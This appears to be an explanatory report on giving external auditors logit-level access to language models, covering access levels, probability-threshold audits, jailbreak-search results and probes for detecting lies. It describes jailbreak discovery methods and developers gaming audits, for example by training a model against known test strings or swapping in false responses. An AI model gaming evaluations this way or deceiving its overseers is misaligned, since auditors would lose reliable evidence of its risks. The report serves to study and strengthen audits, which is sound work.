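# Giving external auditors logit-level access without exposing model weights

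## What are logits and weights, and what does each side of an audit want to protect?

An external audit of a language model is a test by someone outside the company that developed it. Most outside auditors send prompts and read the replies, much as a paying customer does. Logit-level access would also give them the scores that the model computes for everything it could have written next. These scores help auditors estimate how probable a harmful output is, because a single reply shows only what the model wrote on one occasion. Developers rarely share the scores, partly because they contain information about the model's inner workings, which developers of closed models treat as a trade secret and sometimes as a matter of national security.

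### How a model turns numbers into text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called its vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It does this through a very long series of arithmetic steps using learned numbers called weights.

Training sets the weights. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes the main stage. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. Prompting a finished model does not change its weights. Anyone with the weights file and software that can run it has the model.

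A logit can be any number, positive or negative. To turn logits into probabilities the model applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

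Interfaces that offer such numbers usually return their logarithms, the log-probabilities, which are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 in the example. They do this mostly for convenience. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it, and a product of several hundred small numbers can become too small for a computer to store accurately. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. If the toy model gave the same probabilities at two successive steps, the log-probability of getting the second token and then the third would be −1.41 − 2.41 = −3.82, which corresponds to a probability of about 2.2%.

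Converting logits to log-probabilities removes only their common level. The gaps between the values stay the same (1 and 1 in the example), so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give exactly the same probabilities as those in the example. A full set of log-probabilities is therefore as good as the logits for an auditor who wants to know how likely an output is. In practice, the number of tokens the interface reports on matters more. *Diff Mining* (2026) presents a method for finding out what extra training did to a model by comparing its logits before and after. The method needs only the ranking of the tokens, so it works equally well on log-probabilities, but it runs into problems when a provider returns very few of them, say the top five. The cut-off varies by provider, and an unlikely token, which is often the one a safety auditor cares about, can fall well below it.

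After computing the probabilities, the system has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one, which produces the same text every time. Jurafsky and Martin note that this text is also rather generic and repetitive. Most systems instead draw a token at random according to the probabilities, add it to the text, and run the computation again for the next token.

The system divides every logit by a setting called temperature before applying softmax. A low temperature favours the leading token, and a high one makes the probabilities more even. At a temperature of 0.5 the toy probabilities become roughly 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02; at 2 they become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Other common settings exclude unlikely tokens by keeping only a fixed number of the most likely candidates, or the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen total.

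The probability of an output therefore depends on the sampling settings. In the example, the third token has a 9% chance at one temperature and less than 2% at another, with the same weights and logits. An auditor with the full logits can calculate this probability for any settings, while one who sees only replies gets one sample at a time, under whatever settings the developer allows.

### Black, grey and white boxes

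Auditors describe their level of access to a model in terms borrowed from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) sets out the usual definitions for AI. Black-box access lets an auditor choose inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as sampling probabilities or activations (the intermediate values computed between input and output). White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would change the result), and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further).

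Logits usually count as grey-box access, though usage varies. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), which deals with simple yes-or-no classifiers, classes probability scores as grey-box and notes that people sometimes call logit access white-box, even though the auditor doesn't see the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is inconsistent. Its glossary gives logits as an example of grey-box access, but its list of access types puts them under "sampling interfaces", together with ordinary querying and separate from both model internals and weights. The list better reflects how models work, because a model outputs logits at every step and a black-box interface discards them after picking a token.

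Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a finer scale in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They consider access to the model, information about the model and time to work separately, then combine them into three levels, which they match to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice. In the table, an API is the channel through which an auditor's software sends requests to the model, and a safety filter is a separate program that screens prompts or replies.

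| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query it through an API; test earlier versions and versions without refusal training; read its written reasoning; switch safety filters on or off | Minimal | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning, a choice of sampling algorithm, log-probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Substantial | At least 20 business days |
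| AL3 (white-box) | All of AL2, plus full access to logits, activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal of the auditor's choosing, and full access to safety filters | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days |

The paper's overview of access methods puts "logit access" in the grey box with log-probabilities, but its access levels list log-probabilities at AL2 and full access to logits only at AL3. Logits and log-probabilities carry almost the same information about likelihood, so an auditor measuring probabilities loses little by stopping at AL2 if the interface reports log-probabilities for enough tokens. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for today's developers.

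*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same scale but places logits one level lower. The report was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google, and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Its table of access types has a "Query and Inference" row, which covers what an auditor gets back when prompting the model. That row puts final outputs and refusals at AL1, and logits and the model's raw chain of thought at AL2. Weights and activations are in a separate row, "Model Internals (Read)", where full access to the weights requires AL3. Under this scheme, an auditor can ask for logits without asking for any view of the weights.

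### Secrets on both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that both the model's owner and the auditor have secrets to protect. Let $P_M$ be the set of things the owner wants to keep from the auditor, and $R_E$ the set of things the auditor (the "evaluator" in the paper) needs from the owner. If these sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. Let $P_E$ be what the auditor wants to keep from the owner, and $R_M$ what the owner needs from the auditor. If these overlap as well, the problem is mutual, and protecting only one side is not enough.

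Developers want to protect the weights because training the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars as of early 2025, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and a thief who takes the weights gets the result without paying for it. Developers also want to protect the architecture, meaning the type, number and size of the model's layers. Better architectures contribute to broader algorithmic progress, which, on an estimate the paper cites, halves the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. OpenAI gave "the competitive landscape" as its reason for leaving such details out of its GPT-4 report. Developers guard their inference code, the software that runs the model and chooses its tokens, because elaborate sampling procedures can now get better answers from the same weights. Finally, they want to protect their training methods, training data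 and the design of their safety measures.

Logits fit the scheme a little awkwardly. They belong in $R_E$ because the auditor wants them, and a single token's probability is hardly worth protecting. But the developer worries that an auditor could use a great many logits to infer details of the architecture, which belongs in $P_M$, and this inference is what makes $R_E$ and $P_M$ overlap.

The auditor mainly wants to protect its test prompts and methods. If the prompts end up in training data, a later model may do well on them from memory, so the test no longer measures what it did. Some prompts are also dangerous, such as those that test knowledge relevant to national security. To show why methods need protection, Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The company's software recognised the official test from signs such as steering wheel position and speed, and ran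 the emission controls properly only during the test. They point out that an AI developer could cheat more easily, because it normally knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. A probability audit seems especially vulnerable, because a developer that knew the exact strings under test could train the model to make them less likely while leaving close paraphrases as likely as before.

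Current practice protects the auditor poorly. Audits commonly run through an API on the developer's servers, where the developer can in principle record every prompt. Some developers promise certain customers that they will retain no data, but the paper found it unclear whether auditors get that promise or could check that developers keep it. As a precaution, the makers of ARC-AGI, a collection of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one.

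The developer may want assurance that the auditor stays within agreed limits and handles confidential material safely, and the most direct way to get it is to watch what the auditor does. Some proposals for deeper access require this. In the system described in OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, the auditor writes test code against a mock version of the model or its data, submits the code for approval, and receives only the answer to the approved question. This protects the developer's assets well, but it also normally shows the developer the test.

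Some people would count that openness as a benefit. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour had it known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but argue that deeper access would bring many of the same benefits, though auditors would rediscover some things the developer already knew. That argument is persuasive only if auditors actually get the deeper access, because an auditor with neither the logits nor the developer's help is badly placed.

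### Copying the weights and inferring facts about them

When a developer says that outside access could expose its model, it may have either of two very different events in mind.

One risk is that someone steals a copy of the weights. The copy is exact and complete, the thief can run or retrain it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. The thief needs access to the storage or memory that holds the weights. An interface that returns logits is designed not to give that access, because only the logits leave the server.

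The other is inference, where someone who sees only a model's outputs deduces facts about the model from them. Logits make this easier because they carry far more information per query than text does. Charnock and colleagues warn that log-probabilities can reveal architectural details such as the hidden dimension, which is the length of the lists of numbers passed between a model's layers. This gives the observer only partial knowledge of the model, and knowing the hidden dimension is not nearly enough to run it.

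Distillation trains one model to imitate another from its outputs. It also works from the outside, but it produces a new model with its own weights that behaves roughly like the original. The literature often uses the same terms for distillation and theft. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses "model extraction" for attempts to clone a deployed model by querying it repeatedly. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes more carefully between copying a model's behavior and recovering its parameters or architecture.

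Hurel and colleagues define "model theft" broadly enough to include both distillation and theft of the weights, but they link each to a different kind of access. Querying a model, with or without logits, can enable distillation, while read access to its internals can enable someone to take the weights themselves. They rate the risk of model theft as high for read access to internals and medium for querying, meaning that querying makes theft meaningfully easier but isn't its main mechanism. These ratings are indicative judgements from expert discussion, and the one for querying covers plain text replies and logits together, so it doesn't isolate the risk added by logits.

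Copying the weights and inferring them from logits call for different defences. Sealed hardware or encryption can stop an auditor from copying the weights, but doesn't make inference any harder if the auditor still receives exact logits. Rounding the logits or returning fewer of them makes inference harder, but doesn't stop an intruder on the server from copying the weights.

Stronger access to a model does not always make the model easier to copy. Under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, an auditor can run any process on a model indirectly, including tests that use its weights and gradients, but has no way to copy the parameters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) suggests that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, which is a fair description of the standard categories of access.

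## What does a probability-threshold audit measure?

In a probability-threshold audit, an auditor checks whether a model's probability of producing a prohibited output exceeds a stated limit. Very small probabilities matter because popular models answer many queries. If a model gets a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will give one harmful answer a day on average, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026).

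### The probability of a whole response

The probability of a whole response, like that of any passage, is the product of its token probabilities:

$$P(r \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r_1$ to $r_n$ are the tokens of the response. Suppose a prohibited answer is three tokens long. The model gives the first token a probability of only 0.02, because it would normally begin with a refusal. Given the first token, the second has a probability of 0.5, and given the first two, the third has a probability of 0.6. The whole answer has a probability of 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.006.

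An auditor who can read log-probabilities can submit a prompt and a chosen answer together, and the model computes the probability of every token in the answer in a single pass, without having to generate the answer itself. The interface must report the probabilities of the tokens the auditor chose, however unlikely they are, and interfaces that return only the top few tokens often won't.

### Why sampling is a poor substitute

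Without probabilities, the auditor has to draw replies and count. If an output has probability $p$, the chance of missing it in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

samples. That is about 500 for the answer above and about three million for an output with a probability of one in a million. If three million samples turn up nothing, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability is below about one in a million. Measuring it is harder still. A standard error of 10% takes around 100 sightings, which at one in a million means 100 million samples, all for one prompt under one set of sampling settings.

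Most safety tests sample only one or a few replies per prompt. Angell and colleagues tested how much harmful output this misses, using 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark and five small models with published weights. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most probable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% got at least one. The figures for Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, were 0.3% and 17.9%. Another program judged the answers, and its rare mistakes add up over this many samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would raise at least one false alarm on about 63% of the requests. The 74% figure therefore calls for some caution, but the general finding that testing single answers misses a lot of risk seems sound.

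Sampling works well for more common behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method OpenAI uses before releasing a model. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. Their study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, although the worst for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Outsiders can run a version of it on public chat logs, with somewhat larger errors.

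Statistical extrapolation can estimate risk over more attempts than were sampled. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used 100 samples to predict how often an attacker would succeed given 1,000 tries. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline method. This tenfold extrapolation is useful, but still far from reaching probabilities of one in a million.

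### The jailbreak oracle problem

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, gave the threshold audit a formal statement, which they call the jailbreak oracle problem. A jailbreak here is a response that the model's safety training should have prevented. The problem has five ingredients: a model $M$, a prompt $x$, a decoding strategy $D$ (the rules for picking tokens), a judge $J$ that returns 1 for a prohibited response and 0 for any other, and a threshold $\tau$. The question is whether any response $\hat r$ exists such that

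$$\Pr\nolimits_D[\hat r \mid M, x] \ge \tau(|\hat r|) \quad \text{and} \quad J(x, \hat r) = 1$$

where $|\hat r|$ is the length of the response in tokens.

The threshold depends on length because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number that is at most 1. Suppose a model typically assigns a probability of 0.8 to each token it generates. A ten-token response then has a probability of about 0.11, and a 100-token response about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A fixed threshold of one in a million would exclude every typical 100-token response, harmful or not. A threshold low enough to admit them would also admit ten-token responses that are very improbable for their length.

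Lin and colleagues therefore compare each response with ordinary text of the same length. They define $L_n$ as the expected probability of the first $n$ tokens when the model writes a response at least that long, and set

$$\tau(n) = \varepsilon \cdot L_n$$

The auditor chooses $\varepsilon$. In its experiments, the paper estimates $L_n$ from the models' answers to harmless prompts and usually sets $\varepsilon$ to 10⁻⁴, which it describes as covering jailbreaks that may appear once in every 10,000 generations.

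That description is too generous, and it seems better to read $\varepsilon$ as a measure of how unusual a response is for its length. In the example above, the threshold for a 100-token response would be 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so nobody would expect to see that exact response in 10,000 tries. It might belong to a large family of similar responses that together would appear about once in 10,000 tries, but the definition doesn't require this.

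The focus on single responses also makes a negative result less informative. For example, there could be 10,000 differently worded harmful responses, each with a probability of one in a million. An auditor using a threshold of one in 100,000 could correctly report that no response exceeds it, even though the total probability of a harmful response is 1%.

### What the search found

Checking every response is impossible. If the model chooses among ten tokens at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible responses of just 20 tokens. Lin and colleagues built a program called BOA that begins with ordinary sampling and then searches less likely continuations, trying the more promising ones first. It ends in one of three ways:

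- Sat: it has found a prohibited response above the threshold, which it returns.
- Unsat: it has finished its search without finding one.
- Timeout: it has run out of time.

A Sat result is much stronger evidence than an Unsat result. Anyone with the same access can take the response that BOA found, recompute its probability and read it, so the example proves the answer if the judge was right about it. An Unsat result holds only for that search, with its particular prompt, judge, threshold and decoding rules. BOA also takes shortcuts, such as considering at most 512 tokens at each step. Lin and colleagues say that BOA can show that a model is unsafe but can't verify that one is safe.

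They tested eight models with published weights on 128 harmful prompts, allowing ten minutes per prompt on a high-end graphics processor. The table gives the share of prompts for which they found a jailbreak under each model's default decoding settings. The sampling column shows what ordinary random sampling found after processing the same number of tokens.

| Model | Sampling | BOA |
|---|---|---|
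| Vicuna 1.5 (7B) | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 4.7% | 7.8% |

BOA found more in every case, but with only 128 prompts, some of the gaps are small. For Gemma 3, the difference is three prompts. The gain is clearest for the smaller Llama 3.1, where the count rose from 15 prompts to 31.

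On that model, BOA also timed out on 89 of 128 prompts and completed only eight searches without finding a jailbreak. On the 70B version, it timed out on 53 and completed 58 searches without finding one. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller model's longer refusals and larger number of plausible tokens at each step, which make the search tree bigger. An auditor who reported only the jailbreaks found would hide how much of each tree remained unexplored.

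The discovery rate depended heavily on decoding settings. By default, Llama 3.1 8B uses top-p sampling, which here keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a total probability of 0.9. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.95, it is the only token kept, and every other opening has zero probability. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens however unlikely they are, so other openings remain possible, with small probabilities. When Lin and colleagues switched the model to top-k, keeping 5, 10 or 20 tokens, the discovery rate rose from 24% to over 90%. Thirty of the 128 prompts looked safe under the default settings but yielded jailbreaks under every alternative setting they tried.

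The weights were the same throughout, so a result under default settings may be a poor guide to how a service behaves when customers can change those settings. It may also be a poor guide to the model's underlying tendencies if, as Lin and colleagues suspect, safety training has fitted the model to its defaults. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to resist disturbances to its internal activations, held up better as a defence. A model trained this way had a discovery rate of 0% by default and 2.3% under top-k.

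The choice of $\varepsilon$ mattered less. With $\varepsilon$ at 1, a response counted only if it was at least as probable as ordinary text of its length, and BOA found jailbreaks for 12.5% of prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 10⁻⁸ raised this to 31.3%.

### Estimating rare outputs

A search for one bad response doesn't measure how often bad responses occur. Other researchers have tried to estimate that frequency directly, starting with much simpler outputs.

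Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, randomized the prompt instead of the response. They drew strings of tokens from a defined distribution, always took the model's most probable next token, and estimated how often it would be a particular target. Their models were tiny, with one, two or four layers, and the target tokens came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion strings. They measured the true frequencies by running each model on about 4.3 billion strings from each distribution. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce useful estimates.

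The paper compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling draws strings from an altered distribution in which the target is more common, then corrects for the alteration. If the altered distribution makes a string 1,000 times as likely, a hit on that string counts for a thousandth. Activation extrapolation records values inside the model on ordinary strings, fits a statistical distribution to them, and calculates how often the far end of that distribution would produce the target. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling needed gradients, and the better extrapolation method needed activations and the model's final layer of weights. A simple baseline that used only logits did barely better than guessing the same number every time.

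Wu and Hilton still saw promise in extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find real examples. They imagine a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but estimating the probability of that output is easy because the function behaves as if it were random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same small models and found a problem with Wu and Hilton's scoring, which adjusted each method's estimates using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A real auditor wouldn't know those probabilities. In the raw estimates, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while extrapolation tended to overestimate them. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which also needs activations, had less bias but more scatter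 from token to token. Which method did best depended on the penalty for underestimating. With a heavy penalty, the older extrapolation method did better because it tended to overestimate, which a safety auditor might well prefer.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies commercial models, mainly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's reply shows a given behaviour. Testing a few hundred queries won't usually find the most dangerous one among the many thousands that users will send, but the paper found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise predictably with the number of queries.

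$Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The method transforms it into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln Q(n))$, and fits a straight line between the score and $\ln n$, using the ten highest-scoring queries in the test set. On that line, each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies the logarithm of the probability by the same factor. For example, if the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the worst in 1,000 has 0.01, the base-10 logarithm goes from −3 to −2, a factor of two-thirds. Applying that factor twice more gives −1.33 and −0.89, so the forecast is about 0.05 for the worst query in 10,000 and 0.13 for the worst in 100,000.

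In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, with as few as 100 test queries, the share was 72%. The average error in those settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the factor-of-ten range must have missed by a lot. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. They also assume that future queries resemble the test queries, which would not be true of an attacker who adapts to the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) builds on this method by training models so that their worst behaviour is easier to forecast.

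Jones and colleagues needed only log-probabilities for most of this work. They chose a specific harmful sentence, or a revealing keyword within it, and computed its probability after each query. This takes little compute, but it misses every other way of giving the same information, even the same sentence with its halves swapped. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and checked each for the keyword. The forecasts remained accurate, but the sampling took a lot of compute.

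Angell and colleagues tackled that cost with importance sampling on whole responses. They altered the model's activations to make an unsafe version of it, sampled answers from that version, and had a judge pick out the harmful ones. Each harmful answer $r$ then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{P_{\text{original}}(r \mid x)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(r \mid x)}$$

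If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.2 and the original model gives it 0.0002, the answer gets a weight of 0.001, the ratio of the two. Harmless answers get a weight of zero. The average weight over all samples estimates the original model's total probability of giving a harmful answer, in any wording. These estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. The ordinary sampling used as a benchmark took only 10,000 samples per query, so estimates far below one in 10,000 remain largely unchecked.

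This method needs the weights because the auditor must build the unsafe version. The numerator is an ordinary response probability. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions might need only logits and the ability to start the model's answer for it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also deals with whole responses, but its experiments mostly concern the readability of text from a small model trained on children's stories.

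An auditor can sometimes estimate rare behaviour from outputs alone. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often models produced extremely long responses by moving in stages towards prompts that gave longer responses. They estimated that GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about 0.03%, using 1,900 and 3,700 queries respectively. Their prompts were strings of tokens generated by a formula, so the percentages don't directly measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The approach also needs a behaviour that varies by degree, as length does. If a model refuses every time, the auditor has no obvious way to tell which prompts bring it closer to complying.

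### Where probabilities and harm come apart

Even when a probability is exact, its usefulness depends on how well the judge identifies harmful responses. In development tests on Llama 2, Lin and colleagues got discovery rates from 35% with a simple word filter to 70% with the language model they eventually chose as judge. The setup evidently differed from that of their main results, where the rate was 7%, but the range shows how strongly the choice of judge affects the measured rate. They counted the higher rate in that model's favour. It could also reflect more false alarms, which can't be ruled out from the rate alone, although they had picked the judge's basic design for its close agreement with human raters. Some responses are hard to classify, such as one of their examples in which a model declined to write a series of posts calling global warming a hoax, then wrote them anyway as a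 "sample".

Small changes in the prompt can also change the measured probability. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. A low probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the probability is low for other wordings, so an auditor needs to test many of them.

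Many current models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide it. The probability of an answer is then an average over all the chains the model might have written:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, c)$$

where $c$ is a chain of reasoning and $a$ is the answer. Suppose three chains in 1,000 lead the model to a harmful answer with a probability of 0.9, while after all the others the probability is one in 100,000. The true probability is about 0.0027, but an auditor who scores the answer after one typical chain will get 0.00001. Angell and colleagues show how to extend their estimator to reasoning models, but the auditor would need the probabilities of the reasoning tokens as well as those of the answer. Some outputs never reach the user at all: in nearly every GPT-5.4 response that hit the limit in Eshra and colleagues' tests, hidden reasoning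 used up the whole allowance and no visible text came back.

Filters outside the model widen the gap further. If a model produces a harmful answer with a probability of 0.006 and a filter stops 99% of such answers, users receive one with a probability of 0.00006. A filter may also block a prompt before the model writes anything. In the same tests, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the original prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model's own probability still matters if someone gets around the filter or runs a stolen copy of the weights without it. The model's log-probabilities contain no information about the filter, so an auditor has to test it separately to find out what users receive.

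## How much does access to probabilities improve an audit?

How much token probabilities help depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. The question in a threshold audit is about a probability, so reading that probability from the model can save millions of samples. In other audits, such as testing whether a model treats two groups alike or whether a reply is a lie, the benefit ranges from large to negligible, and an auditor without probabilities can sometimes compensate with more queries.

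### Which arguments for deeper access concern logits?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that auditors need more than a model's replies. Its main reason is that a model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Black-box tests have also proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). Tests can reveal failures, but no finite number of queries can rule them out without further assumptions. Black-box auditors also can't test a model separately from its filters, and developers can tune a model to pass tests they know about.

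Logits solve few of these problems, because an auditor with exact probabilities still has to choose the prompts. The paper's table of audit techniques supports this. Four techniques, including test sets and hand-written attacks, need only queries, and five need gradients, activations, weights or fine-tuning. Only one relies on token probabilities, using them to guide an attack's search for a prompt that makes the model misbehave. Casper and colleagues rate even these attacks as second best, since many are inefficient ways to estimate gradients that an auditor with white-box access could compute exactly. The table dates from early 2024 and leaves out methods for estimating rare outputs, most of which came later, so it probably slightly understates the value of probabilities.

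The paper's strongest arguments are for access deeper than logits. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. With outputs alone, the auditor can only search examples for signs of pandering. Logits would reveal smaller shifts, but only for the prompts tried. With activations, the auditor can train a classifier to detect whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information, which is better evidence than many unbiased-looking replies. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that safety training has only hidden, and logits are no substitute for it. The paper makes a good argument for white-box access but gives little reason to think that logits alone would make a weak audit rigorous. It is also a survey, and doesn't measure how much each level of access adds.

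### Fairness and manipulation in small classifiers

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access to probabilities improves an audit in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained on labelled examples to answer an audit question. They varied the probe's access to the model, the amount of data (queries or transcripts) and the compute, meaning the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. At the lowest access level, the probe gets only the model's output. The next level adds the logit or log-probabilities. Further levels add activations from the model's hidden layers (its intermediate stages), starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices.

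The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers that took five numbers and gave a yes-or-no answer. The probe estimated each classifier's gap from between 4 and 100 queries. With the larger probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the logit and the hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the model's outputs define the gap, so an auditor who has seen enough of them already has the necessary information.

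*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* reports larger reductions in queries in some cases. The auditor keeps querying until the evidence shows whether the gap between groups is above or below a legal tolerance. Scores or logits helped substantially for some fairness measures, but they helped little when the gap was close to the tolerance, where audits often ended without a verdict. Audits that use scores or logits also measure something slightly different from what the rule covers, because they compare the groups' average scores or logits rather than the decisions. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5, and everyone in one group scores 0.51 while everyone in the other scores 0.49. The average scores differ by 0.02, but the lender approves all of the first group and none of the second.

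In the second task of Goyal and colleagues, the developer cheats by answering a query with the model's real response to a different input, as a lender might show an auditor another applicant's approval. The probe takes the query and the reported response and predicts whether they match. Its performance is measured by AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

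With only the yes-or-no output, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however much data or compute the probe had. A "yes" is plausible for almost any input, so the probe would have to learn the classifier itself to do better. Averaged over all data and compute budgets, the logit added 0.08 to AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle one almost nothing and the first one 0.05. The logit was the most valuable single step, but it only brought AUROC to about 0.58, which is still poor. These averages include budgets of one query per classifier, at which the probe did little better than guessing even with full access.

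The logit's usefulness depended heavily on how carefully the developer cheated. In the main experiment, the substitute input had a logit of similar size to the real one, so the model's confidence wouldn't reveal the swap. Goyal and colleagues also tried a cruder method that took the nearest input with the opposite answer. Such inputs lie close to the classifier's boundary between yes and no, where logits are near zero, so the logit alone was enough to detect the swaps almost perfectly. A careful developer could presumably falsify the logit too, since it is only one number. Faking several layers of activations that fit together is harder, which gives auditors a reason to want access to the hidden layers for this kind of audit. The experiment didn't cover a developer that swaps in a different model, which calls for other checks.

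### Lies in open language models

The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset of honest and dishonest replies. Each model had judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. The probe classified each reply as honest or a lie based on the question and the reply, without seeing the instructions. The log-probability level added eight numbers that summarised the reply, such as the average and lowest log-probability of its tokens. Two of them measured how widely the model had spread its probability over the possible next tokens. An auditor can't calculate those two exactly from an interface that returns probabilities for only the top few tokens.

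The table gives the average AUROC with 3,000 transcripts and the largest probe. Each column includes the information in the columns to its left.

| Model | Reply text | Log-probabilities | Last hidden layer | All six hidden layers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.961 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
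| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
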